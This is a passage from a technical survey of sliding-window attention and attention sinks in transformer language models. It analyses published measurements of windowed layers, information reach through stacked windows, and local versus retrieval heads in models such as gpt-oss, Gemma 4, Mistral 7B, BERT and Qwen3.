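Experiments in the other direction show what happens when a model trained with full attention receives a window afterwards. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, applied windows to every layer of existing models without further training. They always kept the first four tokens, which count towards the window size. With a window of only 64 tokens, the models retained on average 99 percent of their scores over six multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model has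 to write out a solution, the same window was ruinous:

| Window | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, percent correct | Llama-3.1-8B, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 75.6 | 50.8 |
| 512 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| 256 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 1.7 | 21.9 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

Keeping the sink prevents the immediate collapse but doesn't replace the missing text. With a short window, the model can no longer attend directly to the problem while it is still writing the answer. The two models also differ a lot at the same window size, so the damage depends on how each model learned to use distant tokens.

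By contrast, gpt-oss and ZGCM-1 were trained with 128-token windows and can solve math problems. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because both models also have full-attention layers, while Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues put a window on every layer.

### Measuring sinks in gpt-oss

A common way to detect a sink is to measure how much attention the first token receives. In a windowed layer, this measure can be zero because of the mask rather than the head. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found this in gpt-oss, which alternates windowed and full-attention layers. Once the first token was outside the 128-token window, the mask forced attention to it in the windowed layers to zero, which they call a structural zero. The full-attention layers continued to give it weight.

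Their standard test for a sink skips the first 16 tokens of the text, since early tokens can attend to few tokens besides the first. For each head, it then averages the attention from all later tokens to the first. If the average exceeds 0.3 in at least half of a layer's heads, the layer has a sink.

Consider a windowed layer of gpt-oss and a text of 1,000 tokens. The average covers 984 tokens, but only 112 of them, the 17th to the 128th, can attend to the first token at all. Even if each of these gave it all their weight, the average would be

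$$\frac{112}{984} \approx 0.11.$$

The head would fail the test even though it had the strongest possible sink wherever the mask allowed one. No head in such a layer can pass on a text of 390 tokens or more. On a text of 100 tokens, the window removes nothing and the test works normally, so a researcher who ran it on short and long texts could conclude that the sinks disappear as texts get longer.

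A model-wide average is similarly misleading. Rizwan and colleagues use "sink mass", the average attention to the first token over all softmax layers. On a long text, half the layers in gpt-oss would contribute almost nothing, so the result would be about half the average for the full-attention layers. To avoid this, one can average only over rows where the first token is in reach, or only over full-attention layers.

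Yang and Song chose the second option for an experiment on how sinks form. They edited the token vectors after a windowed layer and measured the sink in three later full-attention layers. Pushing the vectors in one direction rather than its opposite raised the sink's strength by 0.056 on average, and the strength rose on all 30 test texts. This suggests that token vectors can carry the conditions for a sink through a layer whose own map can't show one. The evidence is thin, however, because 95 percent of random edits of the same size produced differences of up to about 0.055 in either direction, just below the measured effect.

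### Learned sink terms

The designers of gpt-oss gave each head a way to dispose of surplus weight without using a token. OpenAI added a learned number to the softmax denominator so that a head can "pay no attention to any tokens". With *b* for this number, the weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im} + M_{im}}}, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im} + M_{im}}}.$$

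The visible weights now sum to less than one. The rest of the weight goes to the learned term, which has no token or value vector and so adds nothing to the output.

In OpenAI's code, which the online commentary *GPT-OSS Attention Mechanisms* reproduces, the head appends *b* to each row as an extra logit, applies the softmax and then deletes the extra column. Deleting the column doesn't restore the other weights, which the softmax has already made smaller. A causal window always leaves the current token open, so *b* can't serve the purpose the commentary gives it, which is to guard against numerical errors in rows where the mask removes every key.

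In the invented row, the three keys inside the window had weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the learned term $e^b$ equals the sum of their exponentiated logits, it takes half the total weight, and the visible weights fall to 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. A dim band in a map of gpt-oss can therefore mean that the head is nearly inactive on that text. A plotting program that rescales each row to its brightest cell would hide the dimming.

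The missing weight also distorts summary statistics. Multiplying each visible weight in this row by its lag and adding the results gives a mean lag of 0.33, half the earlier 0.67. Dividing by the visible total of 0.50 restores the correct figure.

The learned term *b* is the same for every token. MIT HAN Lab contrasts this with a trained sink token, whose key can match some queries better than others. The share of attention *b* receives still varies from row to row. If a query matches some key very well, that key's logit dominates the denominator and *b* gets little.

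The term also dampens renormalisation. Let $z_i$ be its share under full attention. A window then multiplies the remaining weights by

$$\frac{1}{p_i + z_i}$$

instead of $1/p_i$. If the tokens inside the window hold 0.10 of the weight and the learned term 0.80, cutting off everything else raises the remaining weights by only 11 percent. Without the term, a head with 0.10 inside the window would see them grow tenfold. No window can cut off the learned term, because it has no position in the text.

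Still, heads don't always use the learned term when a first token is available. The AI company MiniMax tested a term of this kind in a ten-billion-parameter pilot model (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). The term absorbed much of the surplus in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on a set of tasks for AI agents did not improve consistently, so MiniMax left the term out of its final design.

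MiniMax's model selects a limited number of text blocks for each token instead of using a sliding window. The current block is always included, and the model learned to select the block with the first token even though no rule required it. Its heads could therefore use either of two sinks. In gpt-oss, heads in the windowed layers can use both only while the first token is within the window. Heads in the full-attention layers can always use both, and Yang and Song found that the first token kept some of the attention in those layers too.

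An output gate, like the one in ZGCM-1, can also let a head contribute nothing. It acts after the softmax, so the visible weights still sum to one. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that such a gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their models, but these had only about a million parameters.

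### Image tokens as substitutes in Gemma 4

A windowed head that can't reach the usual sink may put its surplus attention on other tokens inside the window. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found an example in Gemma 4, a family of models that accept images as well as text. They compared ten such models on questions about small details in large photographs. Each model converts the image into a long series of tokens, and in most of the models a few of these tokens received a large share of the attention regardless of the question.

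In the models with only full-attention layers, the main sink was the first token or another early text token. Most layers in Gemma 4 are windowed. Its prompt places the image between some opening text and the question, and an image normally takes about 1,080 tokens, so question tokens in the windowed layers cannot attend to the opening text. At the windowed layer where the effect was strongest, two to five image tokens received 63 to 81 percent of the attention from the question to the image.

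To test whether these tokens were replacing the missing text, Zhang and colleagues reduced the image to 261 tokens. The whole prompt then fitted inside the window. They used the same 100 images and the same prompt, and averaged the results over all heads in the windowed layers. The figures give shares of the question's attention, first with the normal image and then with the smaller one:

| Model | Text before the image | Whole image | Strongest image token |
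|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.00 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.00 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.03 |

When the opening text was outside the window, the image received 0.51 to 0.60 of the attention. Bringing the text back inside the window reduced the image's share to between 0.14 and 0.19, while the text's share rose from zero to between 0.37 and 0.49. In two of the three models, the image token that received the most attention kept about the same share of the image's total, so attention within the image stayed similarly uneven even as the total fell.

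Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment changed two things at once, since a smaller image is also a coarser one. Renormalisation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the only change had been that the text came back inside the window, all other weights would have shrunk by the same factor. In the 12B model, the text took 0.49 of the attention, so the image's share should have dropped from 0.60 to about 0.31, but it dropped to 0.14. The same calculation predicts 0.34 for E2B and 0.32 for E4B, where the measured values were 0.19 and 0.16.

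This calculation treats averages over many heads as if they came from a single row, so it is approximate. But the gap is large in all three models, and the most likely reason is the smaller image, which had only a quarter as many tokens to receive attention. The return of the text probably explains much, but not all, of the image's loss of attention. Widening the window at test time while leaving the image unchanged would be a cleaner test.

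The returning attention spread over the opening text instead of going to one particular token. In Gemma 4's full-attention layers, the main text sink is a marker near the start of the prompt, but that marker received little of the attention when it came back into reach in the windowed layers. The image tokens were therefore taking weight that would otherwise have gone to text in general, not to a single sink.

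The image sinks in Gemma 4 also affected the model's output more than ordinary sinks do. In the four full-attention models with strong image sinks, the sinks held 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16 percent of the attention output's magnitude, because their value vectors were small. In Gemma 4, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and dominated the output of the windowed layers where they were strongest. Removing their contribution changed the output's direction considerably in all three models.

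Such a map is a poor guide to which part of a photograph the model used. In the windowed layers where the sinks peaked, the most-attended image token never lay on the object the question was about. In the best full-attention layer of the 12B model, it lay on that object for 66 percent of the images.

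## Does a banded map mean that a token knows nothing from beyond the window?

No, a windowed map shows only which tokens a head can attend to in one layer. The head collects those tokens' states, the vectors that the layers below have computed for them, and these can already contain information from much earlier in the text.

### How far information can travel through stacked windows

In the earlier example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a window of three kept "it" from attending to "chicken", six places back. With three such layers, information about the chicken can still reach "it" in three steps:

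| Layer | Attending token | Tokens in its window | Tokens its new state can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cross" (4) | 2, 3, 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | "road" (6) | 4, 5, 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | "it" (8) | 6, 7, 8 | 2 to 8 |

In the third layer's map, the brightest cell in the row for "it" may be at "road", even though the information the head gets there is about the chicken.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the general rule. Let $R_l$ be the largest lag from which information can reach a state after *l* layers. Before the first layer, a state depends only on its own token, and each layer adds at most *W* − 1 positions:

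$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l} = R_{l-1} + (W - 1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

With three layers and *W* = 3 the reach is six, just enough for "chicken" but not for "The" before it.

The best-known use of this reasoning is in Mistral 7B. Jiang and colleagues multiplied its 32 layers by its window of 4,096 tokens and got a "theoretical attention span" of about 131,000 tokens, sixteen times the context length they list for the model. The formula above gives 131,040. Both figures are upper limits on how far information can travel, and neither measures how much information travels that far.

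### Xiao's argument for a shorter reach

Guangxuan Xiao, who led the work on StreamingLLM, argued in 2025 that the practical reach is far shorter. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts it on the order of *W*, regardless of how many layers the model has. The argument has two steps. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that run the same layers several times, sets out the assumptions behind each step.

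The first step assumes that every head spreads its weight evenly over its window. It also leaves out the residual connection, the part of a layer that adds the layer's output to the token's existing state. Let $P_l(d)$ be the share of influence that a token at lag *d* has on a state after *l* layers. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) writes the rule as

$$P_l(d) = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{j=0}^{W-1} P_{l-1}(d-j).$$

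For two layers with *W* = 3, the shares at lags 0 to 4 are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Lag 2 has the largest share because information can travel that distance in three ways, by moving two positions in the first layer, two in the second, or one in each.

With more layers, the shares approach a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29*W*√*L*. Xiao takes twice that, 0.58*W*√*L*, as the effective reach, which is about 13,400 tokens for Mistral 7B.

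But the standard deviation measures only the width of the bell curve. Each layer also moves the centre back by (*W* − 1)/2 on average, so after *L* layers it is at lag *L*(*W* − 1)/2. For Mistral 7B, on a long enough text, that would be about 65,500 tokens back, with the 13,400 as the spread on either side. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compares the argument to a classic result on convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. The windows in those networks usually extend equally in both directions, so the steps cancel out and the centre stays in place. In a causal language model, no step goes forwards, so the backward steps are not cancelled and the centre moves back.

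The first step does show dilution. In Mistral 7B, even a token at the centre of the bell curve would have only about 1/17,000 of the influence, compared with 1/4,096 after one layer.

The second step brings back the residual connection and models it as a fixed mixture:

$$h^{(l)} = \alpha\, h^{(l-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, \text{Attn}(h^{(l-1)})$$

Here *h* is a token's state and α is the share it keeps from the layer below. Deng and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as typical for trained models. Information from *d* tokens back needs at least *d*/*W* attention steps, and each step multiplies its strength by 1 − α. This gives the bound

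$$P(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W \rceil}.$$

If influence below 1 percent counts as lost and *C* is 1, the reach is

$$D \approx W \cdot \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.95, the formula gives a reach of 1.5*W*, or about 6,300 tokens for Mistral 7B. The formula doesn't include the number of layers, so Xiao concludes that adding layers doesn't extend the reach.

However, *C* itself depends on the number of layers. A route with two attention steps can use any two of them, so there are 496 possible choices in a model with 32 layers and 2,016 in one with 64. Under the same assumptions, a route contains *L*(1 − α) attention steps on average, each covering about half a window. The average lag of the influence on a state therefore doubles when the number of layers doubles:

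| α | Reach by the 1 percent rule | Average lag, 32 layers | Average lag, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.0*W* | 1.6*W* | 3.2*W* |
| 0.95 | 1.5*W* | 0.8*W* | 1.6*W* |
| 0.99 | 1.0*W* | 0.16*W* | 0.32*W* |

At α = 0.95, about 7 percent of all influence comes from more than two windows back in the 32-layer model, and about 31 percent in the 64-layer model. Under these assumptions, reach therefore grows with depth, but at ordinary depths it is only a few windows, far below *L*(*W* − 1).

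### Where trained models can differ

Trained heads can spread their weight unevenly. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one key at the far end of its window passes on that key's content almost undiluted and moves it twice as far as an average step. Training can also shorten the reach, because heads that concentrate on the last token or two, like those in Song's small models, move information only a short distance per layer.

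The fixed share α is a cruder simplification, because it treats a state as a single quantity rather than a vector of thousands of numbers. A small contribution can lie in a direction that little else uses, and a later layer can then pick it out and amplify it, so an influence of 1 percent isn't necessarily lost.

In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) measured how far back input tokens affect predictions in trained models with 12 windowed layers. They calculated how strongly a small change to each input token's vector would affect the next prediction, then counted how many of the most recent tokens accounted for 99 percent of the total effect.

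| Window | Measured reach | Reach in windows | Maximum, 12(*W* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 768 | 6.4 | 1,428 |
| 160 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 1,908 |
| 320 | 1,536 | 4.8 | 3,828 |

The measured reach is at most about half the maximum, but several times the reach given by the 1 percent rule. The two measures use different cut-offs, so they aren't strictly comparable.

Much of this distant influence was also harmful. Chi and colleagues had trained these models on texts of 512 tokens, and all three predicted worse on texts of 1,024 tokens. The perplexity of the model with a window of 160 rose from 6.4 to 67.4. A model of the same design trained on texts of 1,024 tokens stayed at 6.2 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. A gradient shows that a distant token affects the output, but not whether the effect improves the prediction.

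### Exact retrieval from outside the window

Mistral 7B's theoretical span didn't help it recall exact details. In the retrieval test from *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, version 0.1 failed all 92 trials where the hidden number lay outside its window. When the number was just outside the window, the model usually answered with a sequence such as "1234567890".

The same limit appears with program code. In *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, Assogba and Ren (2024) asked models to complete a line with the random ten-letter string that an earlier function returns. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Mistral 7B and StarCoder2-7B, both with 4,096-token windows, failed once the function was more than about 4,000 tokens back. Changing Mistral's window to 2,048 or 8,192 tokens shifted the point where accuracy dropped.

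One possible reason is that the model must pass a detail along before the question about it arrives. Bai, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *CItruS*, compared the 20 stored states that received the most attention from a later passage of a document with the 20 that received the most from a question about the document. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B Instruct, the two sets shared fewer than a fifth of their states. A model that carries forward the details useful for processing the next passage may therefore drop those needed to answer a later question.

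### What a rolling cache keeps

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether states inside a window still carry information from text that has left it. They ran five models with a cache that held only the latest 512 tokens. The cache kept each token's keys and values as first computed, when earlier text was still available, which amounts to putting a sliding window on every layer. Three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5, were built with full attention. The others were Mistral 7B and the window hybrid Muse Glimmer 30B.

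Each prompt contained a one-token secret code, then filler, then a question asking for the code. The models chose among four candidate answers, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. As a control, DeLise and Cromelin discarded the stored states and recomputed them from the last 512 tokens alone.

In one experiment, the code followed the phrase "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:". When the code was the oldest of the last 512 tokens, this phrase had left the window. The models still chose correctly in 95.8 percent of trials on average, compared with 40.2 percent for the control. The token was the same in both cases, but only the stored state was computed from text that included the phrase identifying the token as the secret.

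The models differed much more once the code itself was out of reach:

| Model | Code one token out of reach | Code nine tokens out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

These distances are a weak test of long-range transmission. The closing question is roughly ten tokens long, so its first tokens could often still attend to the code directly. The final token then only had to attend to those nearby tokens to get the answer.

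Another experiment put the code 31 to 255 tokens out of reach. By the time the question began, the code had left the window, so the filler tokens had to carry it. The prompt also announced early on that the secret would follow a certain marker, and a stretch of filler separated this announcement from the marker and code. The figures are averages over several distances:

| Model | Less than 512 tokens of filler before the code | 512 tokens or more |
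|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 95.4% | 62.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 39.9% |

The other three models were close to chance with the longer filler.

These results show that a model can use information from a token that has left the window, but they don't refute Xiao's estimate of how far that information reaches. The code was never more than 767 tokens from the end of the prompt, or 1.5 windows, which is the reach that the 1 percent rule gives for α = 0.95. Information from the announcement had to travel farther, across up to 1,024 tokens of filler, before the code appeared. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer remained highly accurate over these longer gaps as long as the code was still in the cache. That puts the useful reach at about two windows, near the upper end of Xiao's estimate. No experiment tested a distance close to *L*(*W* − 1).

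Mistral 7B's partial success here is consistent with its complete failure to retrieve hidden numbers. Choosing among four answers takes two bits of information, while reproducing a five-digit number takes about seventeen, so a faint trace of the source can be enough to favour one answer but too little to recover a number.

The two models that did best were also the two originally designed with windows, which suggests that training with windows may teach a model to pass information along. DeLise and Cromelin caution that the models also differ in size, training and numerical precision. In addition, the cache discarded the first tokens of the prompt, so models trained with full attention may have lost their attention sink. That loss alone could have hurt Llama and Qwen.

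### What a band says about the source of information

A mask-imposed band shows that the head took nothing directly from the states of tokens at lag *W* or more in that layer, but not where the information in the nearer states came from. In the secret-code experiment, a bright cell at the code would correctly show which state the head used, but the phrase that made this state useful would lie outside the band.

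In a model that mixes windowed and full-attention layers, the full-attention layers can bring in distant information without passing it through many windowed layers. The model in *InfiX-V1* (2026) begins with a full-attention layer, so even its first windowed layer receives states that can contain information from all the preceding text. To find out whether a particular distant token affected a state, a researcher has to change that token and compare the results, or trace its influence through all the layers with gradients, as Chi and colleagues did.

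## How local are heads that are free to look anywhere?

Many heads in full-attention layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. Most heads in current language models can lose direct access to distant text with little harm, but a minority need it. Published estimates of the share of heads that are local range from 6 percent to about 90 percent, largely because researchers have counted different things.

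### Diagonal heads in BERT

Some of the earliest measurements come from BERT, a language model in which every token can attend to the whole text, including later tokens, so a head's attention map can have a line on either side of the diagonal. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens through a version with 12 layers of 12 heads. Four of the 144 heads gave, on average, more than half their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. These nine are slash heads, which concentrate their attention on one fixed lag.

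Half of a head's attention is a demanding cut-off. If a head spread its attention evenly over a 128-token passage, the previous token would get 0.8 percent, so a head that gives it 10 percent favours it about thirteenfold and still falls short of the cut-off. The cut-off also excludes heads with a strong attention sink. BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, and in layers 6 to 10 these received over half of all attention. A head that gives 60 percent to separators can give at most 40 percent to the previous token.

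*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) instead sorted maps by appearance into five classes: diagonal, vertical (bright columns at the special tokens), a mixture of the two, blocks, and everything else. A classifier estimated how common each class was on a set of language tasks. The diagonal, vertical and mixed classes together made up a large portion of the maps.

The number of maps classed as diagonal in the same set of heads depends on how one treats the sinks. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the classification after removing the part of the attention weights that can't affect a head's output. The vertical and mixed classes shrank, and the diagonal class grew. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports a similar shift from mixed to diagonal after weighting attention by the size of the value vectors, which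 are small at the special tokens.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traces each head's output back to the input words. Measured this way, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, and the words near the diagonal tended to contribute most, even in heads whose attention maps showed only bright columns. A head's output can be more local than its map because the states it combines are already mixtures of neighbouring words.

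A diagonal in BERT can also come from grammar. Clark and colleagues checked how often the word a head attends to most is grammatically linked to the current word, and compared each head with the best fixed offset, such as always choosing the next word. One head found the verb for a direct object 86.8 percent of the time, against 40.0 percent for the best offset, so it must respond to more than position. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4 percent and the best offset 70.2 percent, so it would be nearly impossible to tell whether a head recognizes that relation or simply attends to the next word.

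### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

Researchers have used translation models to test how much the flexibility of attention matters. In these models, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. The usual measure of quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. Their method removed the specialized heads last, including positional heads that attend to adjacent words.

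In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained a small English–German model with five layers of two heads each. For each learned head, they averaged the distance between the current token and the position the head attended to most. Most heads peaked near the current token, and both heads in the first encoder layer peaked within a token or two of it. The decoder's heads varied more.

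The position of the peak says little about the rest of the row. A head that gives 0.10 to the previous token and 0.03 to each of thirty others peaks at lag 1, although 90 percent of its weight lies elsewhere. You and colleagues therefore tested directly whether the models needed learned attention within a sentence. They trained new models in which each of these heads had a fixed bell curve over positions:

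$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(j-c_i)^2/2}, \qquad c_i \in \{i-1,\; i,\; i+1\}$$

The centre $c_i$ gets a weight of 0.40, its neighbours 0.24 each and the next two 0.05 each. These heads have no queries or keys, so the weights don't depend on the words. Each encoder head centres on either the previous or the next token, and each decoder head on either the previous or the current one. The models kept their learned cross-attention, through which the decoder attends to the source sentence, but in a further version You and colleagues fixed the cross-attention weights too.

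| Translation task | Learned attention | Fixed within each sentence | Cross-attention fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small data set | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| English–German, large data set | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 |

Across all eight tasks, fixing attention within each sentence changed the score by +0.4 to −1.2 points. The heads were still needed, since removing them on English–Romanian cut the score from 33.0 to 27.0. Fixed local patterns recovered almost all of that loss. Truncating the bell curve to three tokens lowered the score by another 0.1 or 0.2 points.

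The choice of neighbours mattered more. On the small English–German set, the mixture described above scored 30.3. The score fell to 27.4 when all heads in the lowest and highest layers centred on the previous token and the middle layers kept the mixture.

The models with fixed attention fell further behind those with learned attention on subject-verb agreement as the distance between subject and verb grew. They also relied more on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Removing those layers from a four-layer model lowered the score by 3.2 points with fixed attention and 1.8 with learned attention.

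These results show that a translation model can learn to do without flexible attention inside a sentence. The learned heads in an ordinary model may still have a long-range function, because the models with fixed attention were trained from scratch and could adapt. The sentences also averaged under 30 tokens, and cross-attention could still reach any source word. A language model like GPT-3 has no cross-attention to make up for what local heads miss.

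### The locality bias score

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, replaced the peak with a measure of the whole row. For token *i*, they take the neighbourhood $L_i$ from two tokens before it to two tokens after, and divide the average attention there by the average over all *T* tokens of the text:

$$\text{bias}_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|L_i|}\sum_{j \in L_i} A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} A_{ij}} = \frac{T}{5}\sum_{j \in L_i} A_{ij}$$

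The right-hand form follows because each row sums to one and the neighbourhood has five tokens, except at the ends of the text. A head's score is the average over all tokens and texts. The score is 1 at the uniform baseline.

Pande and colleagues computed the score on 1,000 sentences for each of two translation tasks and four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In four of the six tasks, more than a quarter of the heads scored above 3. The later layers had fewer such heads. Far fewer heads passed each cut-off on a parallel score for attention to distant words grammatically linked to the current one. The comparison somewhat favours locality, because grammatically linked words at most two tokens apart count as local.

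The factor *T*/5 makes the score depend on text length. The table shows this for tokens away from the ends of a text:

| Text length | Highest possible score | Local share of attention needed for a score of 3 | Score of a head with a local share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 3 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 30 tokens | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 60 tokens | 12 | 25% | 6 |
| 128 tokens | 25.6 | 12% | 12.8 |

A head that always places half its attention within two tokens misses the cut-off on short sentences but easily meets it on long ones. Differences between tasks can therefore reflect sentence length as well as what the heads do.

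The team then trained models with only local heads in the encoder. In the translation models, some of the eight heads in each layer could attend to only one position, such as the previous token or the token two places ahead, and others to a band of one or two tokens on each side. BLEU fell from 29.09 to 28.95 for English–Russian and rose from 30.01 to 30.12 for English–German. Models that mixed local and non-local heads did slightly better, scoring 29.34 and 30.83 with four local heads per layer.

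BERT lost more. Here all 144 heads had the same band, and the figures are percentages correct:

| Task | Full attention | Two tokens each side | Six tokens each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.9 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 90.8 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

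Stacking layers loosens the restriction. Over 12 layers, information can travel up to 24 tokens in each direction if each layer reaches two tokens, and up to 72 if each reaches six, which is enough to span many of these texts.

These heads were also less local than a true window would make them, because Pande and colleagues applied the mask after the softmax and did not renormalise. A sliding-window mask would raise the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Here the remaining weights are unchanged, and the weight on distant words is discarded. A distant word can still weaken the head's output by drawing weight away from nearby words, and the head can get rid of surplus attention without a sink. The small losses are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a real window would hurt performance.

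### Which heads need distant tokens?

BERT and the translation models worked with short texts. For language models with contexts of many thousands of tokens, researchers have mostly asked which heads the model needs to find information far back in the text. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) call a head a retrieval head if limiting its attention to recent tokens and attention sinks considerably changes the model's output. They call the remaining heads, which are the local ones, streaming heads.

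To find them, the team gave each head a gate α between 0 and 1 that blends two versions of its output:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{recent tokens and sinks only}$$

All gates start at 1, and the model's own parameters stay frozen. Each training text is a long document with ten random 32-word sequences hidden in it, and the model must repeat those sequences at the end. Training penalizes changes to the model's final states at the repeated words and adds a small penalty for every gate that stays open. The gate of a head that doesn't need distant tokens falls towards zero. Ordinary text gave worse results because the model can predict most of its tokens from nearby context, so it rarely tests whether a head needs distant ones.

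After training, a cut-off divides the heads into those that keep full attention and those that become local. On most long-text tests, Llama-2-7B kept its accuracy with full attention in 25 percent of its heads, and Llama-3-8B did so with 50 percent. In tests on a version of Mistral 7B, accuracy levelled off once the local heads had 16 sink tokens and 64 recent ones.

The difference between 25 and 50 percent doesn't mean that Llama 3 is half as local. In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share one set of keys and values, and the method has to treat the four as a unit. One retrieval head is enough to make the whole group need full attention. If 15 percent of query heads were retrieval heads, scattered at random, the share of groups with at least one would be

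$$1 - 0.85^4 \approx 0.48.$$

### How a retrieval score works

A cheaper method reads the answer off the attention maps. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, insert the same passage, the "needle", near the beginning and at the end of a long document. The retrieval score is the average attention that tokens in the later copy, $N_2$, give to the earlier copy, $N_1$:

$$R = \frac{1}{|N_2|} \sum_{i \in N_2} \sum_{j \in N_1} A_{ij}$$

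If the later copy has three tokens, and they give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of their attention to the earlier copy, the head scores 0.7.

Zhou and colleagues scored the attention heads in two variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for programming and one for reasoning. In both, a small minority of heads scored high, almost all in the second half of the layers. The scores barely changed from one document to another, so a single long text was enough to rank the heads. In the programming variant, they kept the top 210 of 1,536 query heads (about 14 percent) as retrieval heads. The other 1,326 could attend only to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.

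After brief further training, this model averaged 85.5 percent on retrieval tasks with 64,000-token texts, compared with 86.2 percent for the original. The extra training explains little of that result, since RazorAttention, an older method that needs no training, reached 85.1 percent with 15 percent of its heads as retrieval heads.

### Why a low score doesn't make a head local

The retrieval score tests for one behaviour, attending to an earlier copy of the same text. Heads can fail that test for very different reasons. Here are four invented heads on a text of 32,000 tokens, with the share of attention that each gives to different parts of it:

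| Head | Latest 256 tokens | First token | Earlier needle | Everything else | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sink | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Attends to section headings | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Only the top row describes a local head. The sink head would still work if it could attend only to recent tokens and the first few, so an engineer can safely treat it as local, but its map has a bright column and no band. Zhou and colleagues describe the low-scoring majority as relying on local context or sink tokens. The uniform head is as far from local as a head can be without giving distant tokens more weight than nearby ones. The last head retrieves distant content, but not the kind that the test contains.

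The score also leaves out the value vectors. A small weight on a distant token with a large value vector can change a head's output more than a large weight on a sink. Xiao and colleagues compared their gates with a method based on attention weights, using the same hidden sequences, and the gates identified the necessary heads much better.

### Swapping and removing heads in Qwen3-1.7B

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, measured what each head contributes to retrieval instead of where it attends. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 full-attention layers of 16 heads, or 448 in total. They wrote pairs of long prompts that differ only in a hidden answer, such as a number. They then ran the model on the original prompt but replaced one head's output with its output from the altered prompt. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one on the original prompt,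 *m′* the same quantity on the altered prompt, and $m_h$ the result of the swap. The head's importance is

$$I_h = \frac{m - m_h}{m - m'}.$$

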